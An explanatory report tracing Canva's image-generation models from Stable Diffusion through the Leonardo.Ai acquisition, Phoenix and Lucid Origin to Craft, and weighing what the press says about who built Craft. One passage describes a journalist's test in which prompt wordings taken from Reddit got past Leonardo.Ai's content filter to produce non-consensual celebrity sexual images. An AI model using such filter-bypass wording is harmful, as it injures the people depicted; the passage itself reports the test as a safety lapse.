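# Leonardo.Ai's role in building Canva Craft

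## Canva and AI image models before the acquisition

Canva is an online design platform where users start from a template for a poster, presentation or social media post, then change the words and move the pictures. Melanie Perkins, Cliff Obrecht and Cameron Adams founded the company in Sydney in 2013. According to 송 (2026), in *캔바, 디자인용 자체 이미지 모델 ‘크래프트’…구도·글자를 먼저 설계한 뒤 그린다*, they set out to make design easy for people with no training in it. Only about a tenth of users pay. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2025) reported 16 million paying subscribers out of 170 million monthly users. *Canva becomes AI marketing operating system*, from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, gives newer figures of 31 million out of 265 million. Canva bears the computing cost when non-paying users use an AI feature.

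Canva launched its image generation model, Craft, on 22 October 2026. In a company statement quoted in Europa Press' *Canva introduce su propio modelo de generación de imágenes* (2026), Canva credits its in-house AI lab, Canva Research, with creating and training the model from scratch. Craft's origin is in question because Canva agreed in July 2024 to buy Leonardo.Ai, an Australian company with its own image model, and posttoday's *Canva เปิดตัว Canva Craft* (2026) credits Leonardo.Ai's team with helping to develop Craft but doesn't describe what the team did.

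### How a text-to-image model works

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set these in a long first stage, called pre-training, using an enormous collection of captioned images. If the collection is broad enough for the model to serve many tasks, the model is called a foundation model.

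The image model that Canva first used works by diffusion. During pre-training, the training program takes an image from the collection and spoils it with random noise, like the static on an untuned television. With x₀ for the clean image and ε for the noise, the spoiled image is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here t is the noise level, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as t rises. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the added noise, ε. The program compares this estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference. After many rounds, the network can estimate the noise in pictures outside the collection. The caption helps most when the noise is heavy, because the words "a red bicycle" are then the best clue to what the picture shows.

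To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static. The network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the static, and the program removes part of that noise. It then repeats the process on the result, typically tens of times. The early steps settle the rough layout, and the later ones settle the detail. Two runs that start from different static give different pictures for the same prompt, because the static contains no hidden picture to recover.

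Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI released with academic and commercial partners in August 2022, does all this on a compressed version of the image. A 512-by-512-pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers. The compressed version contains 16,384, one forty-eighth as many, and a separate network expands the finished result to full size. This reduction made it possible to generate images on an ordinary graphics card.

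Pre-training is expensive, so many developers instead fine-tune a model that someone else has pre-trained, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of images. Goldman (2024), in *Canva plans to acquire an AI startup criticized for generating deepfake porn*, describes a small-scale version on Leonardo.Ai's platform, where users can train a small model on a set of photos to generate images with a recurring character. Goldman also reports that Leonardo.Ai used Stable Diffusion to launch the platform. Fine-tuning lets a company offer an image service under its own name, with its own look, using weights that another company pre-trained. A model "trained from scratch", taken literally, is one whose developer started with random weights, though the developer could still have reused the code, training data and experience from an earlier model.

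Running a finished model, called inference, costs money for every picture, whereas a template costs Canva little more when a million people open it than when one person does. The cost of an image is roughly the number of noise-removal steps, times the computing in each step, times the price of computing. Many systems run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This nearly doubles the cost. Larger pictures also cost more. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reported that version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion added a default size of 768 by 768 pixels, which is 2.25 times as many pixels as before.

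### Three ways to get a model

A company that wants image generation in its product can use a third-party model, buy a company that already has a model, or train its own.

Using a third-party model is the quickest option. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, and Canva was testing a feature built on it in September. The customer's control depends on how the model is supplied. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and charges for each request, the customer can filter prompts and results but cannot alter the model, and the supplier may raise the price or withdraw the model. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, so a customer can fine-tune its own copy and pays for computing instead of a fee per request. It still depends on someone else for the next version. When version 2.0 came out barely three months after the first release, Meyer found the pictures noticeably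 better and Stability AI's choices controversial. A customer who disliked those choices could keep the old version but would miss the improvement.

Using a third-party model also brings legal risk over its training data. Goldman mentions several copyright lawsuits over Stable Diffusion and says that Canva has long offered its enterprise customers indemnification, a promise to cover certain legal claims. Canva thus accepted some of the legal risk of using a model whose training images it had not chosen.

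Buying a company requires a large upfront payment, but the buyer gets a working model, its code and data, and the people who made it, and can decide what they build next. However, the model was designed for the seller's customers. Leonardo.Ai's customers were creative professionals making concept art, marketing and fashion imagery, whose needs differ from those of someone who wants a legible menu within days. The buyer also inherits any doubts about the seller's training data and depends on staff who can resign.

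Training a model in-house gives the most control, since the developer chooses the data, the size of the network and the balance between quality and running cost. It is also slow, and the result may be worse than models already on sale. Capital Brief, an Australian business news site, reported in April 2026 that the first generation of models from Canva's research division took over two years to develop, though new ones now take as little as a month. In-house models can also cost less to run. In *Canva’s Cameron Adams*, a press interview from the same month, Obrecht, the chief operations officer, said Canva's own models were five to thirty times cheaper to run than frontier models, the most capable on the market, and linked this directly to serving free users. Canva gave no price per image to support the comparison. A company that trains its own models also still depends on others for chips.

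These choices overlap in practice. In April 2026, Capital Brief described the Leonardo.Ai purchase as the seed of Canva's research division. A new model trained by people who joined through the purchase would be in-house by any ordinary definition, so calling Craft in-house doesn't establish how much Leonardo.Ai contributed to it.

### Canva's image tools from 2022 to mid-2024

Canva took up image generation in 2022, when Adobe, Getty Images and Shutterstock were also adding image models to their products. OpenAI had introduced DALL·E 2 that April, and more than 1.5 million people used the test version, according to *Synthetic Images Everywhere*, a review of the year from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

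Canva entered AI image generation with Text to Image. The Verge's *Design platform Canva launches text-to-image AI feature* (2022) described it as an implementation of Stable Diffusion with a few extra safety filters and a custom interface, being rolled out to more than 100 million users. Every user, paying or not, could generate 100 images a day. Few people would use the full allowance, but it shows how much inference Canva was prepared to give away. ForkLog, a technology news site citing Canva's post of 8 November 2022, adds that users chose a style, that each prompt returned a grid of four images, and that people could report violent, sexual, hateful or stereotyped results. Canva's contribution was therefore the filtering and the interface, and neither account mentions any retraining of the model.

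Canva was still using the same supplier four months later, in March 2023, when it announced a large batch of AI features. Gizmodo Australia's *Canva’s New Tool Turns Text Into an Image* (2023) attributed the generated images to Stable Diffusion and the writing tools to ChatGPT. The new features included Magic Design, which could recolour and edit an image that the user uploaded. Sacra's *Canva's shift to prompt-driven design* places Magic Switch and Magic Media after Magic Design, and credits the series with letting users start from an idea and have a draft in seconds. Canva grouped its AI tools under the name Magic Studio, and by July 2024 people had used them more than 7 billion times, according to Sacra's *Canva Shifts to AI-First Platform*. That total includes text and other tools, so it doesn't show how many images were generated, but it gives a sense of how much inference Canva was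 paying for.

Canva seems to have kept using Stability AI's Stable Diffusion model in its product throughout this period. When The Verge covered a newer Canva image tool later in 2024, in *Canva has a shiny new text-to-image generator*, it wrote that Canva already had "its own Stable Diffusion-based AI image generator".

The evidence that OpenAI and Google supplied image models is weaker. On the day Canva announced the Leonardo.Ai purchase, Capital Brief wrote that many of the flashier Magic Studio tools ran on external models from companies like OpenAI and Google. But it did not specify which supplier was behind which tool, and Magic Studio handled text, video and animation as well as pictures. Gizmodo Australia had linked ChatGPT only to text. In October 2026, posttoday wrote that Canva had previously relied on image models from several outside providers, but it gave no names or dates and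 could equally have been describing the years after the purchase. The Verge's 2024 report also mentions third-party apps inside Canva, through which other companies' image models could have reached its users. Stable Diffusion is therefore the only outside image model firmly linked to a named Canva feature before July 2024, though image models from OpenAI or Google may well have been available in Canva too.

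Capital Brief called this reliance on other companies' technology a vulnerability and pointed out that even Microsoft, which had early access to OpenAI's models, was building its own.

Canva had some experience building models. In *Canva's Cameron Adams*, Adams, the chief product officer, said the company trains its own models where it sees a real competitive advantage or where existing models do not meet customers' needs, and gave background removal as his example. This is a narrower job than image generation, because the model only decides whether each pixel of an existing photo belongs to the subject, without following a prompt or inventing anything. Skill at it would help with handling image data and running a model for millions of people, but less with pre-training a diffusion model. Adams did not date the work, so the interview does not show how far it had progressed by mid-2024.

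Capital Brief gives a figure of "over two years" for the first generation of models, but the purchase was announced only about 21 months before the April 2026 report. If the figure is accurate, work on those models began before the purchase, either at Canva or at Leonardo.Ai. Leonardo.Ai is more likely, because it had released a foundation model, Phoenix, by June 2024, while Canva's known image generator still ran on Stable Diffusion. This is an inference from dates, and it relies on a round number from a company's account of itself, which is weak evidence.

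### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: Canva releases Text to Image, which runs on Stable Diffusion.
- July 2024: Canva announces that it will buy Leonardo.Ai, a month after the release of Phoenix.
- October 2024: Canva launches Dream Lab, an image generator that runs on Phoenix.
- October 2025: Canva announces the Canva Design Model, which generates layered, editable designs. Mehta (2025), in *Canva launches its own design model*, quotes the company as saying that it had started with flat images from diffusion models.
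- April 2026: Canva announces Canva AI 2.0, a rebuilt version of its platform, and lists the image model Lucid Origin among its own models.
- August 2026: Canva cuts its forecast for revenue growth by a third, to 20%, after AI features cost more to deliver than it had expected, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 22 October 2026: Canva launches Craft.
- 4 November 2026: Canva announces a restructuring that affects 1,271 people, or 22% of its staff. Some will lose their jobs and others will change roles or face a request to relocate, according to Stan (2026), in *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’*.

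## The 2024 acquisition and what Canva said it was buying

Canva announced on 30 July 2024, Sydney time, that it would buy Leonardo.Ai, which was then about 19 months old. In its press release, Canva listed a platform with more than 19 million registered users, a team of 120 researchers, engineers and designers, and an image model named Phoenix. The team and the model could both have contributed to Craft, but the user base has little bearing on where Craft came from.

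### From game art to a foundation model

Leonardo.Ai launched in December 2022 for game developers. Hughes and Saleski, in *Leonardo AI drives tech evolution using generative AI on AWS*, describe the original aim as letting a studio train a model on its own intellectual property to speed up production. Capital Brief's *Now under Canva's wing, Leonardo.Ai still faces stiff generative AI competition* describes a tool for building character models and sketching environments. The platform's custom models were useful because a game needs many pictures of the same characters in the same style, and a general image model tends to draw a character differently each time.

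*Leonardo.Ai Accelerates Global Growth, Generates 700 Million AI Images* (2023), a press release from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, about one of its customers, reports that by November 2023 users had trained more than 400,000 custom models and generated more than 700 million images. Leonardo.Ai was then producing 4.5 million images a day. It had earlier put new users on a waiting list because its previous cloud provider could not keep up, and it moved to AWS in less than two weeks. AWS also credits its own chips with cutting Leonardo.Ai's inference costs by 60%, though the release does not separate image generation from the language models that Leonardo.Ai was also running. Leonardo.Ai let people generate a limited number of images a day for free, so its engineers had already dealt with inference that brings in no revenue, a problem Canva had on a larger scale.

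These images came from a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which the company used until Phoenix, according to Capital Brief's *Leonardo.Ai is rolling out Australia's first major foundation model*. So for its first year and a half, Leonardo.Ai relied on the same outside model as Canva, but had modified it more.

Leonardo.Ai raised money for more ambitious work in December 2023. Startup Scaleup's *Australian GenAI startup Leonardo.Ai raises A$47 million* gives the sum as US$31 million and the number of users as 7 million. The investors included Samsung Next and Blackbird, an Australian venture capital firm that was also Canva's largest shareholder. The user count had passed 15 million by the time Leonardo.Ai was testing Phoenix, and reached 19 million by the sale. These figures count registrations, so they are not comparable with Canva's 190 million at the time, which counted monthly users.

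### Phoenix as Canva acquired it

Leonardo.Ai launched Phoenix in June 2024. Van Boom's *Canva to buy Leonardo.Ai en route to IPO* called it the first foundation model made by an Australian company, and still the only one at the time of the deal. Before the launch, Fiasson, Leonardo.Ai's cofounder and chief executive, told Capital Brief that owning a foundation model put the company in a different category and would help it raise money.

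The company's two main claims were that Phoenix followed long, detailed prompts more faithfully and that it could put legible words, sometimes whole sentences, into a picture. Lettering is a hard test for an image model because small distortions that wouldn't matter in a leaf make a sign unreadable. Legible text would also appeal to Canva, whose customers make posters and menus. *Leonardo Phoenix Model*, a help page from Leonardo.Ai, adds that users could change a finished image with short everyday instructions and produce images of about five megapixels. It gives no test results for the claims about prompts and lettering.

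According to the same page, users could give Phoenix a picture as the starting point for a new one, and this picture replaced the random noise in the usual diffusion process. Phoenix was therefore almost certainly a diffusion model, like Stable Diffusion. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that later offered Phoenix to its customers, reported that generating a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took 25 steps and 4.89 seconds.

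Phoenix could use the same method as Stable Diffusion without using its weights. Cloudflare states that Leonardo trained Phoenix from the ground up, and *phoenix-1.0*, the model's page on the hosting site Replicate, uses nearly the same words. Both pages promote access to the model and probably repeat what Leonardo.Ai told them. Capital Brief's pre-launch report is somewhat better evidence because it directly contrasts Phoenix with the modified Stable Diffusion that preceded it. None of these accounts gives the number of training images, the size of the network or the computing power used. The evidence suggests that Phoenix was trained from scratch, in which case Canva was buying people who had already pre-trained an image model.

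### Deepfakes and training data

The purchase also brought Canva a reputational problem. In March 2024 Emanuel Maiberg, a journalist at the technology news site 404 Media, reported that he had used Leonardo.Ai to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Startup Daily's *Generative AI startup Leonardo is being used to make deepfake celebrity porn* (2024) reports that crude prompts combining a celebrity's name with the word "nude" triggered Leonardo.Ai's content filter, but prompt suggestions he found on Reddit got past it immediately. Maiberg also found a Telegram group where someone had posted such images, credited Leonardo.Ai and shared the prompts.

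Leonardo.Ai replied that it combined several layers of automatic filtering with human moderation and was adding measures against the workarounds people had used. Startup Daily believed the company had closed the particular gap within a fortnight. When Goldman asked about the matter at the time of the deal, Adams said Leonardo.Ai had "definitely done a ton of work to tighten up their systems". Goldman found some support for this in users' complaints that the filters had become too strict. One said the filter had blocked a phrase about black speckled markings on someone's lips and nose.

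Stricter filters may not stop a determined person. A hacker known as Pliny the Prompter told Goldman that Phoenix would not be hard to break if it resembled other image models, though he said such attacks take luck and many attempts. He was speaking generally and reported no test of Phoenix. Maiberg's findings predate Phoenix's launch, so they count against Leonardo.Ai's earlier models and its filters. They are poor evidence about Phoenix and even weaker evidence about anything Canva built later, because a developer can replace a filter without changing the model.

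Doubts about training data are more likely to persist, since a developer may reuse the data in its next model. The companies gave two descriptions of the data that only partly match. PetaPixel's *Canva Acquires Generative AI Platform Leonardo, Continuing its Expansion* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who had told TechCrunch that the company trained its models on "licensed, synthetic and publicly available/open source data", an answer PetaPixel called vague. Adams told Goldman that Phoenix used publicly available data and open data from Creative Commons, a system of licences that people use to let others reuse their work. Goldman did not report him mentioning licensed or synthetic data.

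"Publicly available" data can include copyrighted photographs that anyone can view on a website without having permission to copy them. Goldman pointed out that nothing proved the data free of copyrighted images scraped from the web. The spokesperson also did not name the model that generated the "synthetic" images. No source reports that Leonardo.Ai used images from its own Stable Diffusion service, but if it did, Phoenix could have picked up some of Stable Diffusion's characteristics even though it started from random weights.

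Canva could limit the consequences for itself and its larger customers more easily than answer these questions. It already offered enterprise clients legal protection, and its terms of service made customers liable for problems with the images they generated.

### The terms of the sale

K&L Gates (2024), the law firm that advised the seller, names the parties as Leonardo Interactive Pty Ltd and Canva, Inc. Its 15 August notice quotes Chris Gillis, Leonardo.Ai's cofounder and chief financial officer, on completing the transaction "in record time", which suggests that the sale closed within about two weeks of the announcement. Allens (2024), which advised Canva, described the acquisition as one of the first purchases of a generative AI company in Australia.

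According to K&L Gates, the purchase recognised the value of Leonardo.Ai's foundation models and its team of 120 researchers, engineers and designers. But that figure covers the whole company, including its finance chief and presumably its support and marketing staff. Capital Brief had put the entire staff at about 120 before the deal, and PhoneArena's *Hit design app Canva expands AI repertoire* reported that all 120 employees, including the executives, would join Canva. Fewer people, perhaps far fewer, could train an image model, and neither company published that number.

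Neither company disclosed the price. The best estimate, which is indirect, is more than A$320 million (roughly US$210 million). Startup Daily's *The price of AI* cites a report in the Australian Financial Review that Blackbird valued its stake at A$29.7 million in June, which the newspaper took to imply about A$320 million for the whole company. A Blackbird spokesperson told the newspaper that the actual price was higher. The calculation works only if Blackbird owned a little over 9% of Leonardo.Ai. Earlier reports had put its share at 20%, which would cut the implied value to about A$150 million, so the spokesperson's remark is better evidence than the calculation.

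Even the lower bound of A$320 million would be more than two and a half times the roughly A$121 million at which investors valued the company in December. Leonardo.Ai released its Phoenix model in between, but its user base also more than doubled, so the rise can't be attributed to the model alone. Startup Daily, citing Capital Brief, reports that the investors chose Canva shares and that the founders also took some cash.

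### What Canva promised

Canva committed in its press release to building Leonardo.Ai's technology into the Magic Studio tools, continuing to invest in Leonardo.Ai's separate platform, and using the new team to strengthen its own research and development.

The first was the most concrete, although the two companies described its pace differently. PetaPixel, citing The Verge, wrote that Canva would "rapidly" integrate Phoenix into products such as its Magic Media image and video generator. Fiasson was more cautious, telling a reporter at SmartCompany, an Australian business news site, by email that it was "still early days" and that the companies were exploring where their platforms might fit together (Jones, *Canva snaps up Leonardo.AI in blockbuster acquisition*). Phoenix reached a Canva product within three months.

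Canva did not promise to stop using other companies' models. *Canva buys local GenAI startup Leonardo.AI* lists three image generators available through Canva: its own Magic Media, OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Imagen. So by July 2024 Canva offered image models from OpenAI and Google alongside the Stable Diffusion-based tool. In its release, Canva presented Phoenix as an addition to Magic Studio and set no date for dropping any supplier.

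The separate platform mattered to Leonardo.Ai's existing customers. Fiasson told Jones that all of Leonardo.Ai's products would continue, including the service that let other businesses build its image generation into their own software. Some of the staff Canva had acquired would therefore keep working for those customers and would not be free for Canva's own projects.

Canva referred to "continued research and development" and long-term opportunities but did not promise a new foundation model, and the only one in its release is the one Leonardo.Ai already had. Fiasson went further, telling Jones that the two teams would collaborate "particularly around foundational model development" and that Leonardo.Ai would keep developing its own model with Canva's resources and licensed data. PhoneArena names Canva Creators, a programme through which Canva licenses content, as one source of that data.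 Access to it would have helped with the weakest part of Phoenix's record, because a later model could draw on images that Canva had permission to use.

Fiasson's remarks fit his account of why he sold. He told Capital Brief that Leonardo.Ai had considered raising another round of investment to expand its research, and that joining Canva let it be "a bit more aggressive". So Leonardo.Ai, at least, planned from the start to work with Canva on foundation models. But Fiasson was talking about extending an existing model. He didn't describe a replacement trained from scratch, or a model that plans a composition before drawing it, as Craft does.

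Canva had acquired AI skills this way before. In 2021 it bought Kaleido, an Austrian company that made a background removal service, and Adams later gave background removal as the example of a model Canva trains itself. Some of what Canva counts as in-house work may therefore have begun in a company it bought. The Leonardo.Ai purchase could have followed the same course, but the deal documents cannot confirm it. How reported that the newcomers would work alongside Canva's existing research and development team. Neither Canva's release nor the K&L Gates notice mentions any arrangement to retain Leonardo.Ai's researchers. Craft appeared almost 27 months after the acquisition, long enough for people to resign, change projects or train new colleagues. The team Canva acquired in July 2024 had built an image model and intended to build more, but later evidence is needed to establish who built Craft.

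## The models released between the acquisition and Craft

Phoenix's path into Canva's products is clear, but later models are harder to attribute. Leonardo.Ai released one of them under its own name before Canva listed it as a Canva model, and Canva announced others without saying which of its staff had made them.

### Phoenix in Dream Lab

In October 2024 Canva launched Dream Lab, a text-to-image generator. Van Boom's *Canva unveils Leonardo.Ai-powered Dream Lab* called it the first tool Leonardo.Ai had built for Canva. It ran on Phoenix and offered more than 15 styles, including illustrations and 3D renders. According to Startups Magazine's *Canva boosts AI and workplace tools with Dream Lab*, users could also supply a picture whose look they wanted, for example to generate stock photos in their company's style.

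Dream Lab's square images were 1,120 by 1,120 pixels, or about 1.25 million pixels, according to heise's *Design app*. Leonardo.Ai had advertised images of about five million pixels for Phoenix on its own platform. Free users got 20 prompts a month and paying users got 500, whereas in 2022 Canva had let every user generate 100 images a day with its Stable Diffusion tool. Smaller and fewer images would have required less computing, but heise gives no reason for the limits.

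Leonardo.Ai had released Phoenix before the deal, so Canva acquired the model with the company. None of the coverage mentions Canva retraining it, so the work on Dream Lab probably consisted of connecting, filtering and running a finished model.

Leonardo.Ai would keep operating as its own entity, according to Capital Brief's *Leonardo.Ai begins a second life under Canva*. Canva's backing gave it access to more GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Fiasson said more computing power would let researchers run more experiments in parallel and explore more kinds of output.

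### Lucid Origin

Leonardo.Ai launched Lucid Origin, a text-to-image model, on 5 August 2025, according to *Leonardo.Ai Launches Lucid Origin* (Hiller, 2025). The date fits a 27 August blog post in which Cloudflare described the model as a recent addition to Leonardo.Ai's range.

The company promoted Lucid Origin for vivid colour, more varied characters, Full HD output, clean text and polished graphic layouts. In the Leonardo.Ai help page *Lucid Origin*, Bhasme contrasts the model with an existing one, Lucid Realism, which Leonardo.Ai had designed for cinematic images that users could turn into video.

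At launch, people could use Lucid Origin through Leonardo.Ai's website and phone apps. Cloudflare offered it to developers later that month. By October, Canva was using it to generate images and design elements, according to The Letter Two's *Canva's New Design Model and AI Assistant*.

Leonardo.Ai disclosed little about the training. Hiller reports that researchers with backgrounds in art and photography helped choose the images, relying on human judgement in a process the company called "model alchemy". Replicate's *Lucid Origin* mentions "curated datasets". Neither source gives the number of images or where they came from. Fiasson said in 2024 that Leonardo.Ai would develop its model with Canva's licensed data. Lucid Origin would have been an obvious place to use that data, but no source confirms that Leonardo.Ai did so.

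It is also unclear whether Leonardo.Ai trained Lucid Origin from scratch. Cloudflare made that claim only about Phoenix, but its post describes each model in just a sentence or two, so the omission is weak evidence of a difference. The post's sample requests use the same settings for both models, including the number of steps and how strongly the prompt guides the image. Lucid Origin is therefore probably a diffusion model too, but so were many unrelated image models, so this doesn't show whether Leonardo.Ai started from Phoenix's weights or from random ones.

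Lucid Origin is best counted as an in-house model, built by the company that Canva had bought. Canva announced the purchase on 29 July 2024, US time, as Goldman reported, and Leonardo.Ai launched Lucid Origin a year and a week later. Some of the work may have begun before the sale, but Leonardo.Ai is unlikely to have held back a finished model for a year while its competitors released new ones. The Letter Two called Lucid Origin a model that Canva had gained through the acquisition, which makes sense if it meant that Canva had gained the people who went on to build it.

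Six months later, The Letter Two made the opposite mistake. Its *Canva Was a Design Platform With AI Tools* (2026) lists Lucid Origin among three "new" proprietary models, eight months after its launch. Canva's press release, reproduced in Agile Brand Guide's *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How The World Designs and Works*, calls the models proprietary but gives no release dates. Canva may have updated Lucid Origin without renaming it, but the release doesn't mention an update.

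### The Canva Design Model

In late October 2025, Canva announced the Canva Design Model, which it called its first design model and said it had built from the ground up. The model's output differs from that of Phoenix and Lucid Origin.

Suppose someone uses an image model to make a poster for a bake sale. The model produces a grid of coloured pixels, and nothing in the file marks which pixels belong to the headline and which to the cake. To change "Saturday" to "Sunday", software has to find the letters, remove them, fill in the background behind them and draw new letters that match the old ones. The model could instead generate the whole picture again, but that may also change the cake.

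A layered design is more like a list of objects. One entry is a text box, with its words, font, size, colour and position. Another is the photo of the cake, and a third might be a coloured rectangle behind the text. The file also records the order in which the objects are stacked. To change the day, you edit the words in one entry, and the cake stays as it was. According to Design Compass' *Canva's new AI model and creative OS*, the Canva Design Model generates layered designs for formats including social media posts, presentations, whiteboards and websites.

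A photo inside a layered design is still made of pixels, and Canva could take it from its content library or generate it with an image model. The Letter Two describes Lucid Origin as generating images and elements, and the Canva Design Model as working with structure, style and spatial relationships, so the two models probably complemented each other. Canva hasn't publicly explained how they work together.

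Danny Wu, Canva's head of AI products, told The Letter Two that the model was medium-sized, much smaller than the largest language models. Canva did not disclose the exact size or any benchmark results. Storyboard18's *Canva rolls out new AI features, including editable design generation* (2025) reports that Canva trained the model on its own design library. Wu also mentioned a $200 million fund, set up in 2023, that pays royalties to designers who let Canva train AI on their work. The interview doesn't establish that every design in the training set came from those designers.

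Users could access the model through a "generate design" button. By April 2026, Canva was also using it in Canva AI 2.0, where users can ask to change one headline or image without altering the rest, as Constellation Research's *Canva revamps its platform with Canva AI 2.0* describes.

Leonardo.Ai may have contributed little to the Canva Design Model, at least in its early stages. The Letter Two reported in April 2026 that Canva had taken two years to build its first design model. Counting back from the model's announcement, work would have begun around October 2023, nine months before Canva bought Leonardo.Ai. Canva has said that its first generation of models took over two years. That figure could reflect Leonardo.Ai's early work on Phoenix, but it fits the Canva Design Model at least as well, in which case the work began at Canva. Leonardo.Ai's researchers could still have joined the project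 after the sale.

Design Compass also quotes Canva's global head of product on "our recent Omni model", which edits flat images from written instructions. Canva's April 2026 list of its models doesn't include one by that name. The executive may have been describing a type of model, so the quote is poor evidence of another release.

### Proteus and I2V

Canva named two more models on 16 April 2026, when it announced Canva AI 2.0. Proteus performs style transfer, redrawing one picture in the style of another. I2V (image-to-video) turns a still image into a video clip. Canva listed both alongside Lucid Origin, with claims about their speed and cost, and added "Canva" to the start of all three names.

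9to5Mac's *Canva AI 2.0 introduces memory, connectors, and automated workflows* describes the new conversational interface as based on these three models. Canva first opened the interface to one million users as a research preview. It is unclear from the coverage whether Proteus or I2V was already running elsewhere in Canva, so they may have been released before April 2026, the date of their first known appearance.

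Canva's press release credits the company's models to its research division, CORE, and describes CORE's methods only in general terms. CORE runs its own training systems and uses reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The release doesn't describe the training data for either model. Canva says a new model can now take as little as a month, which could mean that some are adapted from earlier ones, but it doesn't identify the model that took a month.

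Both functions have precedents at Leonardo.Ai. Phoenix could already copy the look of a reference picture in Dream Lab, and Leonardo.Ai's platform let users animate images from Lucid Origin. Making its own video model was a bigger change for Canva, whose video generator had used technology from Runway, an American AI company, according to a 2024 report by heise. Leonardo.Ai's experience would have been useful for both Proteus and I2V, but many other companies offered the same functions, and no report names Leonardo.Ai as the maker of either model.

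### Whether Craft was Canva's first image model

By October 2026, Canva had already offered its users images from Phoenix and Lucid Origin. Press reports nevertheless described Craft as Canva's first image model, in different senses. *Canva、自社初の画像生成AIモデル「Craft」公開 構図を先に計画し2K出力* (久遠, 2026) called it the first that Canva had developed in-house. *Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026) used "first image generation model" in the headline and "first-ever publicly available" in the summary.

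The claim about public availability is wrong if it covers everything Canva owns. Free users could generate images with Phoenix in Dream Lab from October 2024, and anyone with a Leonardo.Ai account could use Lucid Origin from August 2025. Craft may still be the first image model that Canva itself has offered to outside developers. *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Canva offers Craft both in Dream Lab and to outside developers through a public API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Developers had previously reached Phoenix and Lucid Origin through Leonardo.Ai or hosting companies such as Cloudflare.

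Craft was not the first image model under Canva's name either. The April 2026 press release, issued six months before Craft, lists "Canva Lucid Origin" as the company's image generation model. Lucid Origin launched as a Leonardo.Ai product and took Canva's name later, so Craft could still be the first image generation model to carry that name from launch. That is true only if style transfer doesn't count as image generation, because Proteus, which also produces images, has carried Canva's name since its first known appearance.

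The most defensible version of the claim is that Craft was the first image model Canva Research trained from scratch. Phoenix doesn't contradict this because Leonardo.Ai trained it before the sale. The Canva Design Model doesn't either because it generates layered designs, although Canva built it from the ground up.

If Leonardo.Ai trained Lucid Origin from random weights, then a company that Canva owned had made an image model from scratch more than a year before Craft. The claim that Craft was Canva Research's first such model would still hold, provided that Canva Research and Leonardo.Ai were separate groups in 2025. Credits from that year support the distinction, since Leonardo.Ai, Cloudflare and Replicate all listed Leonardo.Ai alone as the developer, but in April 2026 Canva presented Lucid Origin as part of its own lab's work. If Leonardo.Ai instead built Lucid Origin on Phoenix's weights,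 the claim holds whether or not the groups were separate. The claim is therefore consistent with the known releases, though they don't prove it. 久遠's broader wording, the first model developed in-house, is wrong unless "in-house" excludes Leonardo.Ai.

Canva's announcement, as quoted by 송, called Craft the first frontier model made specially for design. Phoenix and Lucid Origin were general-purpose image models, so they don't contradict this claim, but it is hard to test because "frontier" has no fixed threshold.

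Even the version that survives best leaves Leonardo.Ai's part in Craft open, because researchers who had trained Phoenix could have moved to Canva Research.

### From Lucid Origin to Craft

Lucid Origin is the strongest evidence of continuity among these models because it shows that Leonardo.Ai was still developing image models a year after the sale. Canva therefore owned a group with recent experience of this work 14 months before it launched Craft. Canva also listed Lucid Origin as its own in April 2026, which suggests that it was bringing the two companies' research closer together.

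The order of the releases doesn't show that Craft reused anything from the earlier models. Dream Lab ran on Phoenix in 2024 and offers Craft in 2026, but a company can replace the model behind a feature without reusing any part of the old one. If Craft was literally trained from scratch, it didn't start from the weights of Phoenix or Lucid Origin, but it could still share code or training images with them.

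The training data Canva has disclosed point to a different predecessor, the Canva Design Model. EconoTimes reports that Canva trained Craft on millions of templates from its design library, and Storyboard18 names the same library as the source of the Canva Design Model's training data. Leonardo.Ai disclosed only that people carefully chose the training images for Lucid Origin.

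## What statements and press reports say about Leonardo.Ai's researchers

Leonardo.Ai's researchers could have helped build Craft even if the model shares no weights or training images with Phoenix and Lucid Origin. Press reports from October 2026 say they took part. But no known first-hand statement from Canva, Leonardo.Ai or the researchers confirms this, and the reports don't describe what the researchers did.

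### Statements about Craft

In its launch statement, Canva credits Craft to Canva Research. Some members of that lab may have come from Leonardo.Ai, so the statement doesn't show whether Leonardo.Ai's researchers were involved.

Fiasson, Leonardo.Ai's founder, also commented on the launch. 송, who describes him as Canva's head of generative AI, quotes him praising Craft's layouts, lettering, and pictures of people and landscapes. In the quote, he gives no hint of who built the model. But companies usually have someone responsible for the product make this kind of comment, so Fiasson probably had some authority over the project.

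The claim that Leonardo.Ai's researchers helped develop Craft comes from reporters. On 24 October, posttoday wrote, without giving a source, that Canva's research team had developed Craft with specialists from Leonardo.Ai, which sounds like a collaboration between two groups. Two days later, 송 wrote that Leonardo.Ai's researchers had taken part, and credited this to The AI Insider, a technology news site, but didn't say where that site had learned it.

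The posttoday and AI Insider reports are probably not independent, since they share the claim about Leonardo.Ai and an unusual pair of figures for Canva's value. posttoday gives outside analysts' estimates that the value had fallen from $42 billion to about $35 billion, and 송 attributes the same figures to The AI Insider. According to 송, Startup Daily reported a fall from $38.9 billion to $31 billion. Either posttoday or The AI Insider may have used the other's report, or both may have drawn on the same earlier article, so it is safer to count them as one report.

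If that report was based on a briefing from Canva, the claim is good evidence even though the report doesn't name its source. But a reporter who knew that Canva had bought an image-generation company might have assumed that that company's staff worked on Canva's image model.

Even if the claim is accurate, "taking part" could mean anything from designing the network to only judging images. During internal testing, Canva had designers and researchers compare Craft's pictures with those of competing models.

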